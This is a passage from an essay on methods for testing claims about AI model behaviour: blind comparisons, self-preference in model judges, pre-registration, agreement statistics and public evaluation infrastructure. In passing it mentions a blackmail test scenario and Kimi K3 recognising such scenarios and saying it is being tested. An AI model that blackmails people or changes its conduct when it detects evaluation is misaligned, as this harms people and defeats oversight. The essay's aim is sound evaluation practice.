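Krishnan knew which model he was using, and K2 already had a reputation for good writing. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested how much such expectations matter. They had 162 people use a GPT or Claude model for three tasks: producing an image, writing to a recruiter and inventing funny acronyms. Before starting, each person saw a page with a model's name, release year and scores. For two-thirds of them, the page described a different model from the same company, either stronger or weaker than the one they got.

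Before using the model, people who had seen an overstated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who had seen an understated one. The gap was smaller after they used the model, but it remained. The quality of the finished work, as scored by GPT-5, depended on which model people actually used, not on the description. People's opinions changed according to whether the model had met their expectations, with no clear relationship to the quality of their work.

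The experiment can't separate the effect of the name from that of the scores, and it did not compare one company's brand with another's. It also measured general impressions, whereas a reader comparing two stories side by side has more evidence to judge by. Still, hiding the names takes almost no effort. The tester should also remove any sentence in which a model names itself, hide the reasoning text and put the two answers in random order. Both answers should appear in full at the same time, because Scale AI found that voters tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load.

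Names can influence model judges too. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Gemini chose its own texts 45% of the time when it saw no names, 11% when the texts carried their real authors' names, and 51% when its own texts carried Claude's name. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) points out that real names mix two effects, a judge's preference for itself and the reputation of the named model. Testers can avoid both effects by hiding the names.

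### Model judges prefer their own answers

Model judges could read all 1,920 pairs in an afternoon for much less than $3,200. But hiding the models' names doesn't make the judges impartial. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question with the names hidden.

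A model that ranks its own answer first may simply have written the best one. To allow for this, the researchers kept the answer the same and changed the judge:

bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own author

If the other judges place an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it places it second, the bias is 3 positions. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94, and Qwen3.8-27B the smallest, at 0.32.

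Counting how often each model ranked its own answer above its rivals' would have been a misleading measure of bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its rivals', but the other judges also ranked Opus first, so its bias was a fairly ordinary 0.97 positions. Qwen3.5-122B ranked its own answers above only 30% of its rivals', but still placed them 0.73 positions higher than the other judges did.

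Removing the scoring criteria left the average bias almost unchanged, at 1.26, and revealing the names reduced it by 0.09 positions. This is consistent with the larger effect of names on Gemini, because the bias is the difference between the author's ranking of an answer and the other judges' rankings. If a famous name raises an answer equally in every judge's ranking, that difference stays the same.

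Longer answers also ranked higher, by 1.31 places for each doubling in length, although some may have deserved it for being more complete. The main limitation is that the doctors' review was unfinished, so the study shows how much the models disagree with one another but not which ones judge medical answers well.

In the test of K2, both answers in a pair come from the same developer, so a judge's general preference for that developer's style would partly cancel out. It would not cancel completely if K2 Thinking were the judge, because it would be comparing its own answer with one from an older, related model. It is safest to use judges from companies with no model in the test, show each pair in both orders, and check the judges against human readers on a few hundred pairs. If they disagree, the human result should count, since Krishnan's claim is about prose that people read.

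### Writing the rules before reading the answers

A tester who has seen the answers can almost always find a rule that favours one side. If six kinds of writing are tested and there is no real difference in any of them, the chance that at least one shows a "significant" result at the 5% level is about 26%. If that one were letters, the tester could report that K2 is still better at writing them. To prevent this, the tester publishes a dated plan before seeing the answers. The plan names the main result, here K2's advantage across all six kinds, and treats everything else as exploratory.

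The plan also sets rules for ties and missing answers. A tie counts as half a win. A missing answer counts as a loss, but the tester also reports the win rate with missing answers excluded. Missing answers could matter for K2 Thinking, because the benchmark author Lech Mazur found that it got stuck in loops on many of his puzzle questions.

The scoring guide tells readers what to judge. "Which is better written?" suits the main question because the claim is about writing in general. To show why they prefer one version, readers can also mark specific faults, such as an ending that explains the moral of the story. The guide needs examples of what counts and what doesn't, and two people should independently score some of the same answers to check that they understand the guide the same way.

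The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases on which two coders give the same label. But coders who mark nearly everything "yes" will agree often even if they are guessing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two readers check 100 stories for moralising endings, and each marks 50. By chance they would agree on 50 stories. If they agree on 80, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. Now suppose each marks 90 stories and they again agree on 80. Chance would give 82% agreement (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is about −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

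Kappa is uninformative when one coder marks every case positive, as Agarwal did with the 100 transcripts in which Kimi K3 called the situation a test. The model judges GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found such a statement in 93 and 73 of them, respectively. Because Agarwal always said yes, each judge's observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance both equal the share of transcripts that judge marked yes. Kappa is therefore zero for both judges, even though Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 20 more cases than GPT-5.4.

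Agarwal instead reported an adjusted figure, 2p − 1, where p is the raw agreement. This assumes that chance agreement is always 50%.

| Model judge | Raw agreement with Agarwal | Cohen's kappa | 2p − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.46 |

The adjusted figures distinguish the two judges but add no information to the raw agreement. They also can't show false alarms, because a judge that answered "yes" to every transcript would have scored a perfect 1. Agarwal could have checked for this by mixing in transcripts from GPT-4o, which the audit found never made such statements. The shared sample in the writing test should likewise include plenty of stories without the fault.

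### What zero cases can show

A reported behaviour may not appear in a test even if its true rate is above zero. In Agarwal's blackmail scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did nothing harmful in 100 runs, which is compatible with any rate from zero to about 3.6%. If the rate were r, the chance of seeing no cases in 100 independent runs would be (1 − r)^100. At a rate of 3.6%, that chance is about 2.5%, the usual cut-off for one end of a 95% confidence interval.

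A behaviour that occurred in 3.6% of conversations would appear in 36,000 of a million. To rule out a rate above 1%, a tester needs about 370 runs in which the behaviour never appears, and to rule out a rate above 0.1%, about 3,700. These numbers apply only to the situation tested. A hundred runs of one blackmail story without the behaviour are weak evidence about a different story, because the runs share whatever was unusual about that prompt.

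In the same way, if K2 Thinking answered 100 writing prompts without getting stuck, it could still get stuck about once in 28 attempts.

### Reading and publishing the results

The table shows invented results for the share of comparisons that each model's reasoning answers won, with approximate 95% confidence intervals based on 400 effective comparisons.

| Model | Win rate of reasoning answers | 95% confidence interval |
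|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 50% | 45% to 55% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41% | 36% to 46% |
| DeepSeek | 39% | 34% to 44% |
| GPT-5 | 52% | 47% to 57% |

The other three models average 44%, so K2 leads by 6 points, with an interval of about 0.4 to 11.6. K2 also just passes the 45% standard, since its lower limit is 45.1% before rounding. On these results, Krishnan would have been right that K2 kept its writing ability better than most of the models tested, but wrong about "all others", because GPT-5 did at least as well.

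This conclusion depends heavily on the choice of comparison models. Without GPT-5, the advantage would be 10 points. With a second model that performed like GPT-5, it would be 4 points, and the interval would include zero. The tester therefore has to name the comparison models in the plan.

The tester then publishes all 3,840 answers, including the failures, along with the prompts, settings, votes and code. Other people can then reanalyse only the poems, or recruit new readers if they distrust the original ones, which they couldn't do with averages alone. Agarwal published individual answers to two knowledge tests for the three comparison models but not for K3. From these, Agarwal could estimate each question's difficulty and place the three models on a common scale, but had to leave out K3.

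### When close reading is better than counting

A count is only as reliable as the rule behind it, and sometimes reading the answers is the only way to find a bad rule. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used model judges to check whether 16 models followed rules that AI developers had published for their own models. Most models scored badly on an OpenAI rule about preventing imminent harm. A reader who saw only the scores would conclude that the models did little to help people in danger.

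The researchers then read the judges' explanations. In one case, the judges had failed several models for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life, because they literally applied a rule that required models to offer a disclaimer and only generic advice. Testing more prompts would have made the score more precise, but it would still have been misleading. The researchers also read the answers that scored low on another rule, which required brief refusals without preaching. They confirmed the low scores because many of the refusals were long and judgmental.

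In Agarwal's audit, whenever Agarwal and a model judge disagreed, the judge had missed a statement that Agarwal found. Agarwal traced this to the judges' copies of the transcripts, which stopped after 6,000 characters. Agarwal could not have identified the cause from the agreement figures alone.

Close reading is also the better method when nobody yet knows what to count. Before writing the scoring guide for K2, a tester could read 20 pairs of answers to prompts that the main test won't use, and note what changes when the model reasons. It might use fewer metaphors, or plan a story so carefully that nothing in it is surprising. An experienced editor would probably notice such things sooner than 40 readers choosing between A and B.

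A complaint may concern very long work, for example that K2 Thinking loses a character's voice halfway through a novel. To test this, a reader could mark each place where the voice slips in three complete drafts. That would be more informative than a thousand votes on short passages, which can't settle the question, although three drafts can't establish how often the problem occurs.

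## How public testing could be organised

One person can test one claim about one model for a few thousand dollars. Keeping up with new claims, versions and hosts takes an organisation to choose tests, pay for them and store the results where others can find them. Companies, governments and volunteers each do part of this work for open-weight models, but they mostly measure the models' abilities rather than their character.

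### Who could run the tests

A commercial evaluator can write its own tests, keep them hidden and run them within a day of a release, as Artificial Analysis did with Kimi K3. It can also be fairly open about its methods. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the temperature it uses for reasoning models (0.6 unless the developer recommends another) and explains that the firm retries a failed request up to 30 times and doesn't publish results distorted by persistent failures.

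Companies that build or buy models provide most of the money for commercial testing, and the tests cover what those companies care about. The Artificial Analysis index covers office work, coding, science and general knowledge, but not flattery or tone. An evaluator that sells services to the developers it ranks also has a reason not to upset them. A non-profit evaluator could avoid this problem, but would need donors who care about such tests.

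Government institutes have public funding and can get access that most testers can't. In their joint assessment of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI compared it with closed American models whose safeguards had been switched off. But the institutes work on national security, and their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. A government's report on a rival country's models will also attract suspicion, even when the numbers are sound.

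Joint testing by countries with different interests would be more credible. A possible starting point is a network whose members include Canada, the EU, France and Singapore. It has published a series of posts on good practice, including Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI arranged for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. Evaluators in that position can potentially examine internal model versions, training data and monitoring logs. Both companies can redact what the evaluators publish, and both arrangements are less than two months old, so it's too early to say how much the public will learn from them.

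Open weights make part of this access unnecessary, because anyone with enough hardware can run the model and publish the results without permission. But the weights don't reveal the training data, and by the time outsiders get them, the developer can no longer withdraw them. An evaluator inside Moonshot could have tested K3 before release and compared the company's app with its API. It is unclear whether any company that mainly releases open-weight models has such an arrangement.

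### Pooling volunteers' results

Volunteers have made the most progress on storing results. The EvalEval Coalition, a research group hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and the non-profit EleutherAI, runs a shared database. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the database converts results from papers, leaderboards and testing software into one format. By May 2026, it held more than 200,000 results covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Each record has fields for who ran the test, how they accessed the model and which settings they used. An optional file holds the individual prompts and answers.

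The database keeps conflicting results instead of choosing between them, because a reader who finds only one result has no reason to doubt it. For example, testers reported both 63.7 and 48.8 for Meta's LLaMA 65B on the knowledge test MMLU because they used different testing software.

Individual answers are even more useful. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen benchmarks and compared the answers with the official records. On one reasoning test, the official answers from an open model called Pythia were empty and had scored zero. In the rerun, Pythia gave answers, though poor ones. From the average score alone, a reader could have assumed that the model had answered every question wrongly in the official run.

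Contributors pay for their own tests, so they test what interests them or their employers. Five companies account for 23 of the 24 most frequently tested systems (not counting human baselines), and OpenAI's GPT models dominate. The format only partly supports human preference votes, which is a drawback for testing prose style.

Other projects share tests as well as results. OpenEval stores each test question as a separate entry with the models' responses. Inspect Evals is a library of tests for Inspect, the British institute's free testing software. Since May 2026, according to Inspect Evals' *Prepare Eval For Submission*, contributors have kept new tests in their own repositories and added a pointer to the library. This spreads the maintenance work, but a test may stop working if its author loses interest.

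Pooling results has also shown that a second party rarely publishes a result for the same model and benchmark. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 results, drawn mainly from the same database. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the threshold takes no account of sample size.

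*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a post that promotes the coalition's format, describes the opposite problem, in which companies, academics and auditors keep paying for the same tests. Both problems can exist if most repeat tests go unpublished. The cheapest way to get more published replications may therefore be to persuade people to release those they have already run.

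### Secrecy and checking

Publishing every prompt lets anyone look for mistakes, but developers can then train on the prompts, and models may come to recognise them, as K3 did with the blackmail scenario. If the tester keeps the prompts secret, outsiders have to trust the test. Several designs offer some of the benefits of both approaches.

| Design | Example | What outsiders can check | Main weakness |
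|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a sample of a hidden test | Artificial Analysis's factual questions | whether their own results on the sample look similar | errors in the hidden part |
| Divide a benchmark into public and private tasks | Zapier's AutomationBench | whether a model does much better on the public tasks | both parts need the same scoring and difficulty |
| Let a separate organisation grade the answers | the physics test CritPt | whether the tester's scores match the grader's, if the grader publishes them | errors in the answer key |
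| Hide each set of prompts, then publish it | yearly mathematics exams | everything, after publication | each new set may be harder or easier |
| Publish a digital fingerprint of the hidden files | proposed | whether the files changed, once the tester releases them | the files may contain a bad test |

Results on public and private tasks can be compared only if both are scored the same way. For AutomationBench, Artificial Analysis runs a private set of 657 tasks and gives a model credit for the share of objectives it completes in each. K3 scored higher on this set than in Moonshot's run on the public tasks, but readers can't conclude anything from that about whether K3 was trained on the public tasks unless Moonshot gave partial credit in the same way.

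For qualitative behaviour, hiding prompts and publishing them later is probably the best compromise. A panel could use a new set of prompts every three months, then release the old set with all the answers and verdicts. A developer could train on the old prompts, but the panel would already be using new ones. Outsiders would have to wait three months to look for mistakes, which is tolerable for most claims about tone or flattery.

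Results from different rounds are hard to compare when the prompts change. Suppose K3 refuses 10% of harmless requests in the first round and 14% in the second. If its weights and settings are the same, the difference comes from the new prompts, chance or both. The panel can estimate how much harder or easier the new set is by running several old models on both sets, then adjust for it. This works especially well for open-weight models because testers can keep the old weights, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model. The adjustment will still be wrong for a model that reacts unusually to the new prompts.

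The fingerprint in the last row is a hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the code. A tester can publish the hash before a test and the file afterwards, so anyone can check that they match. *PRML tamper-evident pre-commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a request for funding, proposes a standard format for such commitments and acknowledges that adoption is close to zero. A tester could still commit to ten plans and reveal only the one that gave the desired result, so a public register would have to show how many plans each tester had filed.

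### Measures already in use

The coalition's database has standard fields for test settings, but contributors often leave them empty. *Evaluation Cards* reports that 96.5% of results lack at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Across 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers' entries included none of the basic settings, while outsiders' entries included an average of 16.6% of them.

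Some of the missing settings may be public elsewhere, for example on a tester's methodology page. But for ordinary tests the check covers only the temperature and the maximum answer length, so a result could pass without naming the host, the precision, the system prompt or the filter. Since voluntary forms have produced so little, the operators of databases and leaderboards could decline to rank a new result until the tester fills in these fields. They could still store older results, clearly marked as incomplete.

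Registering test plans in advance has worked in other fields but has barely begun in AI. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues point out that most jurisdictions require researchers to register their plans for clinical trials, and that registration tends to reduce false positives. Under their protocol, evaluators set goals, design the test and write a plan, then register all three before running the test. They can change the plan later if they record what they changed and why. This flexibility suits AI testing, where a host may fail or a model may return empty answers halfway through.

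None of the 635 benchmarks in *Evaluation Cards* had a link to a registered plan. Some testers may have registered plans without linking to them, but registration is rare and will probably stay rare while testers gain nothing from it. Journals or funders could make it more common by requiring a plan, as many already do in psychology.

Contributors to *Every Eval Ever* can't change a record after the maintainers accept it. They have to file a correction or retraction, so readers can see both the mistake and the fix.

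The panel could go further and give developers a formal right of reply. It would send them the results and configuration, but not the hidden prompts, two weeks before publication and print any reply in full. Z.ai might well have spotted the settings problem behind GLM-5.3's first hacking score in Japan, although the testers found it themselves. The developer should not be able to delay publication. It might use the two weeks to change a closed model, but it can't change an open model's weights once the panel has downloaded them.

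Singh and colleagues proposed five reforms for Arena, and a standing panel would need similar rules. Arena now lists the models it removes, but it has not accepted the proposed ban on withdrawing scores or the proposed cap on private variants, which they suggested setting at three at a time.

The other two reforms concern which models voters see. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to retire equal shares of closed, open-weight and fully open models, such as the bottom 30% of each group. That would protect open developers' access to data, but it could also remove a closed model while keeping a weaker open one. There is a stronger case for their other proposal, that Arena favour match-ups between models whose relative strength is most uncertain, so that each vote adds as much information as possible. Of all the proposed reforms, the ban on withdrawing scores matters most for a panel that tests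 behaviour.

### Protection for testers

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) asked AI companies for two commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits if they tested in good faith and followed rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Companies could let universities or non-profits vouch for researchers, or give suspended researchers a transparent appeal. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues based the proposal on their own experience and on discussions with other researchers, who said that accounts were suspended without warning and that researchers tended to choose safer topics.

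Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that none of the seven developers it examined offered comprehensive protection for third-party research. The Federation of American Scientists reported that more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter supporting such protection.

A legal route failed later that year, when the US Copyright Office refused to exempt research on bias and trustworthiness in AI from the law against breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), the office thought the researchers' main obstacles were companies' terms of service, not digital locks, so an exemption would not have helped them. The office did not oppose the research and suggested that Congress or other agencies might act.

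The idea has had more success as a voluntary scheme. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that connects businesses with security researchers, launched a standard safe harbour for AI testing. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that companies that adopt it promise not to sue good-faith researchers and to support them if others do. OpenAI and Anthropic had their own, more restrictive programmes. Anthropic's, for example, asked researchers not to disclose a flaw publicly without notifying the company.

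In August 2026, OpenAI revoked Agarwal's account key, and a promise not to sue would not have helped. Testers in that position need the technical protection Longpre and colleagues proposed. Testers of open-weight models need it less, because nobody can revoke access to a downloaded copy. They can reduce their remaining exposure by also using open-weight models as judges, after comparing those models' judgements with human readers' judgements.

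### Proposals for claims and replications

A public register of untested claims would connect users who notice a behaviour with people able to measure it. The closest existing example is *Evaluation Cards*, which the EvalEval Coalition describes as treating every published evaluation as a claim. But it starts from test results, so a user's remark that K3 flatters less than Claude can't be included until someone produces a score.

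An entry in the new register could give the claim's exact wording, its earliest source, the model and host, and a result that would count against the claim. Some of the tests would be cheap. To check the claim that K3 identifies itself as Claude one time in ten, a tester could ask it 300 times who made it, using varied wording and several languages. If 30 answers named Claude, the 95% confidence interval would be about 7% to 13%. At 500 tokens an answer, the test would use 150,000 tokens, which would cost about $11 even at $75 per million, the price of Claude Opus 4.1, an expensive closed model.

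The register could also publicise false accusations for months before anyone tests them. Its editors should require at least one full transcript with settings for each claim, and remove claims that nobody can state precisely. They would also need to guard against companies submitting complaints about their rivals. Ranking claims by the number of people affected and the cost of a test would be fairer than ranking by votes.

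Replications need a reward as well. *Every Eval Ever* offers co-authorship for significant contributions, which is valuable to academics but not to most hobbyists. A panel could pay a flat fee for a replication, agreed before anyone knows the result, so that testers would earn the same whether they found nothing or something alarming.

### What a small panel would cost

The estimate below is for a panel that tests eight open-weight models four times a year. Each round covers five behaviours, with 240 prompts per behaviour and two answers per prompt. That gives 2,400 answers per model per round, or 76,800 a year across all eight models. The estimate also includes long tasks with tools, each repeated eight times to measure consistency.

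The prices come from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, except for wages and replication fees, which are assumptions. The table uses the prices for Claude Opus 4.1, which cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, compared with $0.10 and $0.40 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. For long tasks, it uses the average cost per attempt from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a research project that spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts, or $1.84 each.

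| Item | Calculation | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Models' answers | 76,800 answers × 5,000 tokens × $75 per million | $28,800 |
| Three model judges | 230,400 verdicts, each with 2,000 tokens read and 500 written | $15,600 |
| Human readers | a tenth of answers × 2 readers × 5 minutes × $20 an hour | $25,600 |
| Long tasks | 8 models × 4 rounds × 50 tasks × 8 attempts × $1.84 | $23,600 |
| Private run of one large model per round | 4 days × 24 hours × 64 chips × $2.50 an hour | $15,400 |
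| Outside replications | 12 × $1,000 | $12,000 |
| Testing subtotal | | about $121,000 |
| Two staff | 2 × $150,000, including overheads | $300,000 |
| Total | | about $421,000 |

The estimated cost of the models' answers is probably far too high, since open models are usually much cheaper than Opus 4.1. At $3 per million tokens, the answers would cost about $1,200. The estimate for long tasks could be far too low. If each attempt cost ten times as much, the total would rise by $212,000. The private run lets the panel check its hosts against a copy it controls. Private runs for every model in every round would cost about $123,000 a year, so the panel should normally rent access from hosts that don't belong to the developer.

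The total is still modest compared with the cost of testing what the strongest models can do. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) put that cost at millions of dollars a year. Most of the panel's budget would pay for staff, so a university that lent two researchers could run the panel for much less. Several funders would be better than one, provided none could choose the tests or block a result.

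Testers have drastically shortened some benchmarks. One project cut MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. The panel couldn't be shortened as much, because a hundred prompts may be enough to rank models by knowledge but will often miss a behaviour that appears in 1% of answers. Even the full panel would measure common behaviours much better than rare ones. If a behaviour never appeared in the 480 answers, which might be equivalent to 400 independent ones, its true rate could still be almost 1%.
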